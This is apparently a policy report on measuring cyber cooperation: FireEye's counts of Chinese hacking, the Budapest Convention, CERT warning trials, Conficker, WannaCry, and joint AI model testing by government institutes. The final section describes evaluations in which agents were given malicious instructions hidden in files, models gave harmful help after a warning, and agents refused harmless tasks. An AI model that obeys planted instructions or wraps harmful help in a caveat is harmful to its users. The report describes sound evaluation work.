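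The graph shows "active" compromises, so it must count a break-in again in each month that the hackers stayed or came back. Some accounts describe these figures as attacks per month, but at 60 new break-ins a month the total would have passed 262 within five months. A break-in can take a long time to come to light. One group entered an American software company's network in December 2012 and was still returning in early 2016. By the time of the report, investigators had had about three years to discover a break-in from 2013, but only weeks for one from May 2016. The counts for the last months on the graph, which are the months after the accord, are therefore probably too low.

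The count also includes spying that the accord allowed. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some were after navigation software or technology for American military projects. In several cases, FireEye saw no data leave the network. It admitted that it often couldn't tell commercial from military espionage without knowing who ended up using the data.

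Even so, the decline was probably real. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little reason to invent a decline. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese hacking. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also reported less hacking from China that year.

### Why Chinese hacking declined

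In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing commercial secrets, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. The decline began shortly afterwards, so the indictment could have helped to cause it. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, because Obama authorised sanctions for hacking only in April 2015, and reports that he was preparing to use them against Chinese companies did not appear until that August. The threat might explain a further drop just before Xi's visit, although FireEye suspected that China wanted to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

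Another explanation lies in Chinese politics. Xi was fighting corruption in the army and bringing its hackers under central control, and some of them may have been stealing secrets for companies on the side. James Lewis, the former adviser to the UN experts, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the accord because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, combines the two explanations. He suggests that American accusations showed Xi what his own units were doing, and so helped him carry out reforms he already wanted. This would explain why an indictment might have mattered even though officers who stayed in China had little to fear from an American court.

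The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, accepts that FireEye, where he worked, could have missed some of them. But its customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies, and he thinks some security company or victim would almost certainly have noticed if hacking had continued on the earlier scale. That is a good argument that stealth isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a smaller number of better-hidden thefts. Some hackers may have changed targets. Segal cites a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

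In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) argues that the accord made an existing decline in hacking faster and steadier. By his estimates, read by eye from FireEye's graph, monthly break-ins fell from 35 in December 2014 to 15 in August 2015 (57%), and then from 10 in September 2015 to 3 in May 2016 (70%). But the second fall is a difference of only seven break-ins, and several of those could be missing because they hadn't been discovered yet. Monthly counts close to zero also can't vary much, so the steadiness isn't strong evidence either. The accord may have helped to keep hacking low, but FireEye's data aren't enough to establish that.

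### How long the restraint lasted

Even in 2016, some of the change looked like a reorganisation. China Digital Times (2016) quotes a New York Times article in which American intelligence officials said much of the hacking had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies. Those agencies could more easily claim to be seeking national security secrets, which the accord did not protect.

In November 2018, the NSA official Rob Joyce accused China of violating the accord but also said that attacks had dropped dramatically, according to South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) reports that he had seen China's behaviour "erode over the past year". By his account, the restraint had held for about two years.

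The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China may have intended only to avoid getting caught, not to stop stealing. Burke gives other possible reasons. Xi may have seen the accord as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Donald Trump took office. Chinese officials may also have counted the theft of technology with military uses as national security spying. The Trump administration made that easier by treating economic security as part of national security.

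### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and took effect for its first members in July 2004. Rwanda became its 78th member in January 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). Members must make hacking and related acts crimes under their own law and help foreign investigators obtain electronic evidence. A country can join with reservations, which exempt it from particular duties.

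*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) tested whether the convention reduced distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a server with so much traffic that real users can't reach it. Attackers often send each piece of data with a random false return address. The server replies to those addresses, so anyone monitoring a block of unused addresses receives some of the replies and can see which server is under attack, even if its owner never reports it. The study used a sample of attacks with these random false addresses, recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

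Twenty-three of the countries began enforcing the convention on various dates. The researchers compared the change in attacks on each country after enforcement began with the change in other countries over the same days. Suppose attacks on a new member fell from 100 a day to 66, while attacks on similar non-members fell from 100 to 75. The researchers would attribute to the convention only the 12% reduction from 75 to 66, not the full 34% drop. They also allowed for each country's existing trend, its number of internet-connected computers, its unemployment rate and its own cybercrime laws.

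Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by an estimated average of at least 11.8%. The reduction was up to 68.7% for countries that enforced it without reservations, according to a summary by the lead researcher's university, HKUST (2017).

The estimate depends heavily on the countries and years compared. The coefficients in the paper's appendix imply a reduction of about 16% when the sample includes only the 23 enforcing countries, a useful check because countries that choose to join may differ from those that don't. Comparing countries that began enforcement in 2006 with non-members gives a reduction of about 44%. Attacks on enforcing countries were about 28% higher than expected in 2004, showed no clear difference in 2005, and were 22% to 23% lower in 2006 and 2007 and 34% lower in 2008. Police cooperation may take a few years to work, but that would not explain the increase in 2004,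 when only the earliest members were enforcing the convention.

### Reservations and displaced attacks

Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, and Hui and colleagues found no reduction in attacks where a reservation limited international cooperation. They singled out a reservation about preserving stored data for other countries. An investigator tracing an attack may need a foreign internet company to keep connection records it would otherwise delete. They conclude that attackers worry about cooperation between police forces.

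They also collected posts from a hacker forum. One user pointed out that investigators can't get the records of an attacker who goes through a country that doesn't cooperate with theirs. But another wrote that no one ever gets caught. Most of the posts also date from after the period studied.

A reservation limits the help a country gives to others, whereas the study counted attacks on the country's own computers, so the link between the two is indirect. Other governments might give less help in return, or attackers might see the country as an easy place to operate. Countries that make such reservations might also have weaker cybercrime policing in general.

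Some attacks appear to have moved to non-enforcing countries. Attacks on these countries increased, and they were more common in countries whose networks had a larger share of their connections to enforcing countries. The 11.8% therefore can't be read as a reduction in attacks worldwide. Suppose a member and a non-member each suffer 100 attacks, and the convention merely moves five from the first to the second. The member would then have about 10% fewer attacks than the non-member (95 against 105), but the total would still be 200. The researchers considered the deterrent effect of piecemeal enforcement "ambiguous at best".

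Earlier studies had similar results, although they share an author with this one. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, studied where attacks came from rather than whom they hit. They estimated, using data from 62 countries from 2003 to 2007, that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, found that enforcement in one country increased attacks originating in others.

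### What made measurement possible

The Budapest study is much better evidence of cause and effect than FireEye's count. Because countries joined at different times, Hui and colleagues could compare members with non-members while the internet changed for both. The US–China accord had a single start date and no comparison group. FireEye's report has no matching count for Russian or Iranian hackers, for example, which could have shown whether American companies were simply getting better at keeping out hackers from any country.

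A known start date matters only for measurement. In the Chinese case, it revealed that most of the decline came before the accord.

Researchers in both studies needed an act that outsiders could detect, and the accord's narrow prohibition didn't provide one. A breach depended on the hackers' intent, which outsiders couldn't see, so FireEye counted break-ins instead. The Budapest Convention covers many crimes, and the researchers chose one that leaves traces in internet traffic. Even that data could miss attacks, because an attacker who stopped using random false addresses would have disappeared from it. Neither study tests whether narrow wording makes anyone behave better.

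Outside observers made both measurements possible, and Porter argues that these observers also encouraged China to comply. By documenting the overall decline, he says, companies such as FireEye may have stopped a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics. Nobody has tested this, and public exposure did not work quickly on its own. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly linked a Chinese army unit to years of corporate theft, but the monthly figures did not peak until September.

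The evidence that consequences matter is stronger. The accord contained no penalties. Chinese hacking fell soon after the American indictments, but Xi's reforms fit the timing about as well. The Budapest data are more informative because 46 of the countries in the sample passed cybercrime laws without joining the convention. Enforcing the convention was associated with fewer attacks even after controlling for such laws. The reduction was larger in countries whose networks connected mainly to other enforcing countries, but not in countries whose networks connected mainly to those with their own cybercrime laws. Being able to pursue an attacker across borders therefore seems to have mattered more than having a penalty in domestic law, at least for this type of attack between 2004 and 2008.

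## What experiments and incidents show about CERT cooperation

CERTs send warnings across borders. Researchers have tested such warnings in randomised trials, so there is better evidence about their effects than about the effects of certificates or norms.

### From the Morris worm to a network of teams

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same computers until they became too slow to use. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere soon worked out how to stop it, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and couldn't receive the emailed instructions. Within weeks, DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon University to give people one known place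 to call.

More teams followed, but they had trouble coordinating when another worm got into NASA's network in October 1989. The next year, several of them founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 700 member teams from governments, universities and companies. FIRST can't order a team to do anything. It is useful mainly because members know whom to contact and have some reason to trust them, since existing members sponsor each new team.

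The EU has had a more formal arrangement since 2016, when a directive created the CSIRTs Network. Each member state appoints at least one team, and ENISA provides the secretariat. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report to these teams flaws that attackers are already exploiting. That duty began on 11 September 2026, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure.

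### How a warning travels

Suppose a researcher in Canada scans the internet and finds 300 badly configured servers in Poland. The scan gives her the servers' IP addresses but not their owners' names. She can look up each address in WHOIS, the public registers that list a complaints contact for each network. Or she can send the whole list to Poland's national CERT, which checks it, sorts it by network and forwards each part to the right operator. The operator may be a hosting company that must then contact the customer who runs the server. Using the CERT saves the researcher a lot of work, but it adds a step at which the warning can be delayed or lost.

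The sender can limit who sees a warning by labelling it under the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains:

- RED: only the individuals who receive it;
- AMBER: people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know (AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients);
- GREEN: the wider security community, but not the public;
- CLEAR: anyone.

For example, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that American agencies wrote with their Japanese and Dutch counterparts, is labeled CLEAR. The labels aren't legally binding, and teams respect them mostly because a team that leaks will stop receiving warnings. But the labels can also delay repairs, because a CERT that receives a RED warning about hospital software can't tell the hospitals until the sender agrees.

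### The first randomised trials

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, became public in April 2014. Almost three weeks later, many servers were still vulnerable. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere identified 4,648 contacts for the affected networks and randomly split them into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May, so the second group served as a comparison for the nine days in between.

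After eight days, 39.5% of the early group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the late group. The late group caught up after the researchers emailed it too, and both reached about 57%. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had acted on it, but some had missed the machines on the researchers' list. The emails probably helped because they told operators which machines to fix.

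The Heartbleed researchers did not use CERTs, but some of them did in a later trial. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) covered three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls that did not protect newer (IPv6) internet addresses, and servers that attackers could use to amplify DDoS attacks. The researchers randomly assigned network contacts to different treatments. They emailed some contacts directly. For others, they sent a list of affected networks to the national CERT, or asked US-CERT, the American government's team, to pass it to its counterparts abroad. A control group got no warning, except in the firewall trial, where the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone and used the 25 days before the warning as a baseline.

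The table gives the share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine two days after the warning.

| Who received the warning | Firewalls | Industrial control systems |
|---|---|---|
| Network contact (detailed email) | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| National CERT | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

National CERTs needed about two days before their warnings had any effect, so these figures slightly understate how well they did. But direct emails still did better over the full two weeks, by a statistically significant margin. By then, contacts who had received a detailed email were 2.4 times as likely as the baseline to have fixed a firewall, and three times as likely as the control group to have fixed a control system. Even so, no more than 18% of any group had fixed anything. Contacts in the US-CERT group did no better than those who got no warning. Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never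 forwarded the lists, and one national CERT told them it had received nothing. No kind of warning made a difference to the servers used in DDoS attacks.

National CERTs did better in another 2016 trial, by researchers at Saarland University in Germany. The researchers found 43,865 websites running a vulnerable version of the publishing software WordPress, and 925 well-known sites with a scripting flaw. They divided the sites at random into five equal groups. For the first group, they sent messages to standard addresses such as info@ or webmaster@; for the second, to the sites' registered owners; for the third, to the hosting companies; and for the fourth, to trusted intermediaries. They sent no messages about the fifth group. The intermediaries were the CERTs of 20 countries, FIRST, and Ops-T, a closed community of network engineers.

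After a month, 25.9% of the WordPress sites in the intermediary group no longer had the flaw, compared with 26.5% in the owner group and 23.3% in the group that got no message. WordPress sites often update themselves, which explains why so many unwarned owners fixed the problem. Warnings made a bigger difference for the scripting flaws, which had no ready-made update. The share of sites fixed was 16.8% for intermediaries, 13.5% for standard addresses, 11.4% for owners and 2.2% for no message. But each of those groups had only 185 sites, so a gap of three percentage points is about six sites.

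Much of the intermediaries' result also came from Ops-T, which opened 36 of the 70 scripting reports the group viewed. Eighteen of the 20 CERTs reacted to the researchers' email, but ten of them never opened a report. Those ten may have forwarded the links without opening them, but the researchers thought it more likely that they forwarded nothing.

The results of the two trials therefore differ. In one, using a CERT worked worse than writing to the owner, and in the other it worked about as well. One likely reason is the quality of the addresses. For half of the WordPress sites in the standard-address group, every email bounced, and a CERT helps more when the finder has no working contact.

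### Newer trials

*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports the most impressive figure for CERTs. Some name servers, the machines that translate domain names into numerical addresses, were configured so badly that a stranger could redirect a domain to another site. The researchers warned national CERTs in three rounds in 2017 and 2018, and by the end 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers were safe.

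However, the researchers contacted only Japan's CERT in the first round, and that round accounts for most of the drop in vulnerable domains. A single Japanese network hosted the servers for 95% of the 382,000 vulnerable domains. After the researchers contacted the Japanese team, only about 43,000 were left worldwide. This drop could be a great success for one well-connected CERT, but there was no comparison group, and the Japanese team couldn't find out from the operators what they had done.

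The second round did have a comparison group, but it was not randomised. The researchers warned 44 teams in a European CERT community and compared them with 36 teams outside it. The warned teams' networks fixed a slightly larger share of their servers (20.4% compared with 19.2%) but a smaller share of their domains (14.2% compared with 22.3%). A separate analysis of timing found that the warned group made fixes faster soon after the emails. Overall, the comparison offers only weak support for the conclusion in *Don't Get Hijacked* that CERTs need to be involved in such repairs.

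*Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a stricter test of whether warnings get operators to block outgoing data with a false return address, the technique used in the DDoS attacks counted in the Budapest Convention study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,320 operators to receive either no warning or a warning sent by private message, through a national CERT, or on a public mailing list for network engineers. In Brazil, a leading CERT sent the warnings itself. None of the warnings worked better than sending no warning.

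Some operators in every group, including the control group, started blocking false addresses during the trial. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed this to their messages, a mistake they think an earlier study made. In a survey, operators said they lacked the time and expertise to block false addresses. Blocking also mostly protects other people's networks, so an operator gains little from it.

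A CERT can also write to the owners directly under its own name. Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, had Germany's federal CERT, two hosting companies and a university send nearly the same emails to 581 owners of hacked websites. With times capped at 56 days, owners took an average of 41.9 days to fix the site after an email from the CERT, 39.6 after one from a hosting company and 39.8 after one from the university. Owners who got no email took an average of 51.6 days. The differences between the senders were not statistically significant.

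The assignment was only partly random, because hosting companies wrote to their own customers and the researchers made sure every school and hospital was warned. In interviews, several owners who had not fixed their sites said they had thought the email was spam. One doubted that a federal office would bother with such an unimportant website.

How a warning is delivered and what happens to people who ignore it seem to matter more than who sends it. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a trial with 1,359 German website operators. Within a month, 48.9% of those warned had fixed a privacy leak, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Letters were more effective than emails by up to 25 percentage points. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a tougher approach, in which an internet provider quarantines a customer's connection until the customer fixes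 the problem. Lone and colleagues put the resulting repair rate at about 87%, even though customers could easily have ended the quarantine themselves. A national CERT usually has no power to quarantine a network in its own country, let alone one abroad.

Recipients' limited time is becoming a bigger problem as AI finds more software flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, an Anthropic programme called Glasswing had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by July 2026, and such reports were overwhelming maintainers.

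### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, using a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Every day, each infected machine generated the same list of 250 meaningless domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those names to send new instructions to all the machines.

Researchers worked out the formula Conficker used to generate domain names, so they could calculate the next day's names and register them first. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies, volunteers and the organisations that manage internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group to do this systematically. Conficker's creators responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 national domains. The group had to persuade registries worldwide to block names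 nobody had yet used, and most agreed within weeks.

This was an achievement of cooperation, because no company had authority over all those registries. The malware's creators still got some new software onto infected machines, which could pass updates directly to each other, but they never used the whole network for a major attack. The attention may have deterred them, so it isn't certain that the blocking prevented one. Governments played a small part. The group's own review, written for the US Department of Homeland Security, reported very little help from American agencies.

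The review considered the group's biggest failure to be that it did not get infected computers cleaned up. National CERTs and internet providers could get lists of infected addresses in their countries, and some governments set up centres to help owners. Researchers at Delft University of Technology later compared the clean-up across countries and found that the centres had no visible effect. Six years after the group took over the domains, nearly a million machines were still infected.

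### WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, using a leaked American hacking tool that NotPetya's makers also used the following month. It encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, noticed that the malware tried to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered it for about $11 to track infections. He learned only afterwards that the malware shut itself down whenever it got an answer from that address.

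One researcher stopped most of the damage, partly by luck. Microsoft had released the fix in March, and on the night of the attack it also released one for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Neither the researcher's work nor Microsoft's fixes depended on an agreement between governments.

The EU's CSIRTs Network used its emergency procedures, and ENISA set up a task force and called the response the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level. The national teams exchanged technical details and advice. The shutdown Hutchins discovered worked only on machines that could reach his domain, which a cautious network owner might have blocked as malicious, so CERTs advised owners to leave it open. This advice probably saved some computers, but nobody has measured how many.

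The English hospitals had also received warnings. Britain's National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had told them in March and again in April to install Microsoft's fix. Every infected organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. As in the trials, many recipients did not act on a correct warning, and NHS Digital had no power to make them.

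### Sanctions and the UN directory

FIRST is incorporated in the United States and has to follow American sanctions and export rules. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and all its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022. The UN norm against attacking CERTs doesn't cover excluding them from FIRST.

A Polish team can still email a Russian one, but suspended teams lose access to FIRST's mailing lists and meetings, where much of the trust between teams develops. This hurts both sides in practice because criminals still use hijacked servers in Russia. Some national teams also belong to intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so a foreign CERT that sends it an unpublished flaw has to consider whether GCHQ might exploit the flaw.

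The UN has its own contact directory, which does not depend on FIRST. Since May 2024, states have been able to list diplomatic and technical contacts there for use in a serious incident. UN staff check the entries with "ping" tests, sending a message to see who replies. dig.watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that the tests continue but that states have given "highly mixed feedback" on using the directory. States also declined to adopt a standard message template that UN staff proposed in 2025. According to NAIIS, Russia in particular pressed for improvements to the directory at the July 2026 session. Russia's exclusion from FIRST may be one reason.

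A ping test shows that somebody reads the inbox, but not that they can act on a request. In the Saarland trial, 18 of the 20 CERTs would have passed a ping test, including the ten that never opened a report. A more useful test would measure how long each contact takes to find the owner of a particular server.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

The warnings in the trials told recipients exactly what was wrong, but sometimes the finder thinks that is too dangerous. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but did not name any algorithm or describe any methods. The companies told the US government first and consulted it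 on what to disclose and when. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say that NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

The American government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, in two notices that seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three agencies, including the NSA, jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if, for instance, only a rich state could exploit the weaknesses, and only against a few valuable targets, but outsiders can't check this without the details.

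Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to the news site The Record. The agency has its own expert cryptographers, so its confirmation is better evidence than the finders' word alone. But it learned of the discovery from the Americans, and the public doesn't know whether it reproduced the results or only reviewed what they showed it. The separate discoveries by two companies add some support, although it's unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses.

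A government that hasn't seen the evidence can still act on the warning by moving to the newer standards, which is the remedy whichever algorithm is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the problem seriously. But the warning doesn't help a hospital that can replace only a few systems a year decide which to replace first. Estonia had a similar problem with ROCA, when the notice from Austria was too vague for officials to connect it with their own identity cards.

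A claim can sometimes be checked independently even if the method behind it stays secret. If a weakness lets someone forge digital signatures, for example, a government could create a new key, keep the private half secret and challenge the finder to forge a signature. Anyone with the public half could check whether the forgery worked without learning how the finder did it. The test would reveal which kind of signature is weak, so it might have to take place in private. It also requires an attack that is already practical, and the companies' attack may not be, since they say there is no immediate threat.

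## What joint tests of AI models by government institutes have shown

CCRA members limited their recognition of deeper evaluations partly because two laboratories might reach different conclusions about the same product. Since 2024, government AI institutes have run joint tests that show how far their findings agree when they test the same AI model.

### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science carried out most of these tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after its members met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents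 the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announces Britain's new role as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

China is not a member of the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation, so an invitation seems unlikely. Members can still test Chinese models whose files are public, but they cannot compare methods with Chinese evaluators through the Network.

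The Network has published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for later ones and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The models tested are long out of date, and even at the time the members cared more about methods than scores, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about testing.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the text doesn't answer. MMMLU covers 14 languages, and only the American institute ran it.

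The three institutes got different scores when they tested the model on school maths, even though each problem has one right answer. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the gap came from differences in how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. A program that cuts the model off before it states its answer, for example, will mark a correct solution wrong. Once the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

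The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 when Singapore added four examples. It scored 82.7 when the American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although their margins of error were 0.4 and 0.3 points. Those margins presumably covered only chance variation within each institute's own setup, so a government that saw only the American result would not have known that another competent institute had got 73.3.

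### Ten languages and an automated grader

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Singapore led the main part, which used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of which asked for help with acts such as violent crime, invasions of privacy or piracy. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Australia and Japan also ran their own in Mandarin and Japanese. Annotators from the institutes then judged the responses in the languages they knew.

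*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

A third AI model also graded the responses. Its verdicts differed from the human ones for 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on hair from a named man. The tested model described the kind of sample needed and recommended talking to a lawyer. The automated grader accepted this response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

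Human graders also apply their own country's standards. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test for misuse were no longer valid in that setting. A government that accepts another country's count of unsafe responses is therefore also accepting that country's standards for what is unsafe.

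The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate cybersecurity test led by Britain. The test ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, and on the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench. Members agreed on the prompts and software in advance, which avoided much of the debugging that the pilot had needed, but also meant that nobody learned whether a separately built setup would have given the same result. The Network warned readers not to treat any of the results as showing whether a model was unsafe or fit for release.

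### Agents that commit fraud, leak secrets and hack

In July 2025, every member except the United States took part in an exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. That part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for a crime. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. A third kind was harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

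*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

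Automated graders did worse than in the previous exercise. Two of them disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. They were too lenient in most languages and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and both graders classed the request as harmless. If a grader's mistakes all went in the same direction, a disagreement rate of 23% would shift a model's pass rate by 23 points, as large as the gap between the two models.

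Britain led the hacking part, which tested two other models on Cybench and on 79 mostly easier tasks from a benchmark called Intercode. The institutes changed one setting at a time, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In the full report, Seah and colleagues say that Model E did worse at higher temperatures and that Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the British institute's summary of the same experiment, reports the reverse. Somebody evidently swapped the labels, probably in the summary, since the full report gives a reason why Model F would be less sensitive. The mistake did little harm here, but a government that relied on the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the two models, even though the test itself was sound.

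### Who actually ran the tests

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models themselves. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

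Much of the joint work therefore did not repeat anyone's test. An institute that grades responses generated in Singapore can find grading mistakes, but it won't discover that Singapore's software cut the model off too early. The pilot caught that error because three institutes had each run the model themselves.

### How the setup changes a score

Although the pilot showed that the prompt can matter a lot, different instructions made no significant difference in the hacking tests, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools. UK AISI reports that the two models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. Some of these failures may reflect the test more than the model, although a stronger model might have found a way round the faults.

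The computing budget is usually a limit on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Each attempt at a hacking task was limited to 2.5 million tokens. Doubling the limit barely improved Model E's success rate, even though the model had reached the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, because it mostly used the extra tokens on approaches that weren't working. UK AISI warns that more capable models may make better use of a larger budget, so a limit that was more than enough in 2025 could now be too low to show what a model can do.

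The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. For 57% of the Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its average score over ten attempts will be about 20%. If the evaluator counts the task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, the model has an 89% chance of passing, since all ten fail only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. If most attempts must succeed, the chance is below 1%. The right measure depends on the use. A hacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, whereas a company that wants a reliable assistant needs most attempts to work.

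### ARC-AGI-3

The test setup still matters with the strongest current models. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar games where it must work out the rules. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, reports scores from two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

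ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000. In November 2026, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness. Fable 5.2 therefore leads on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model's best published score is compared.

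OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the test setup. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

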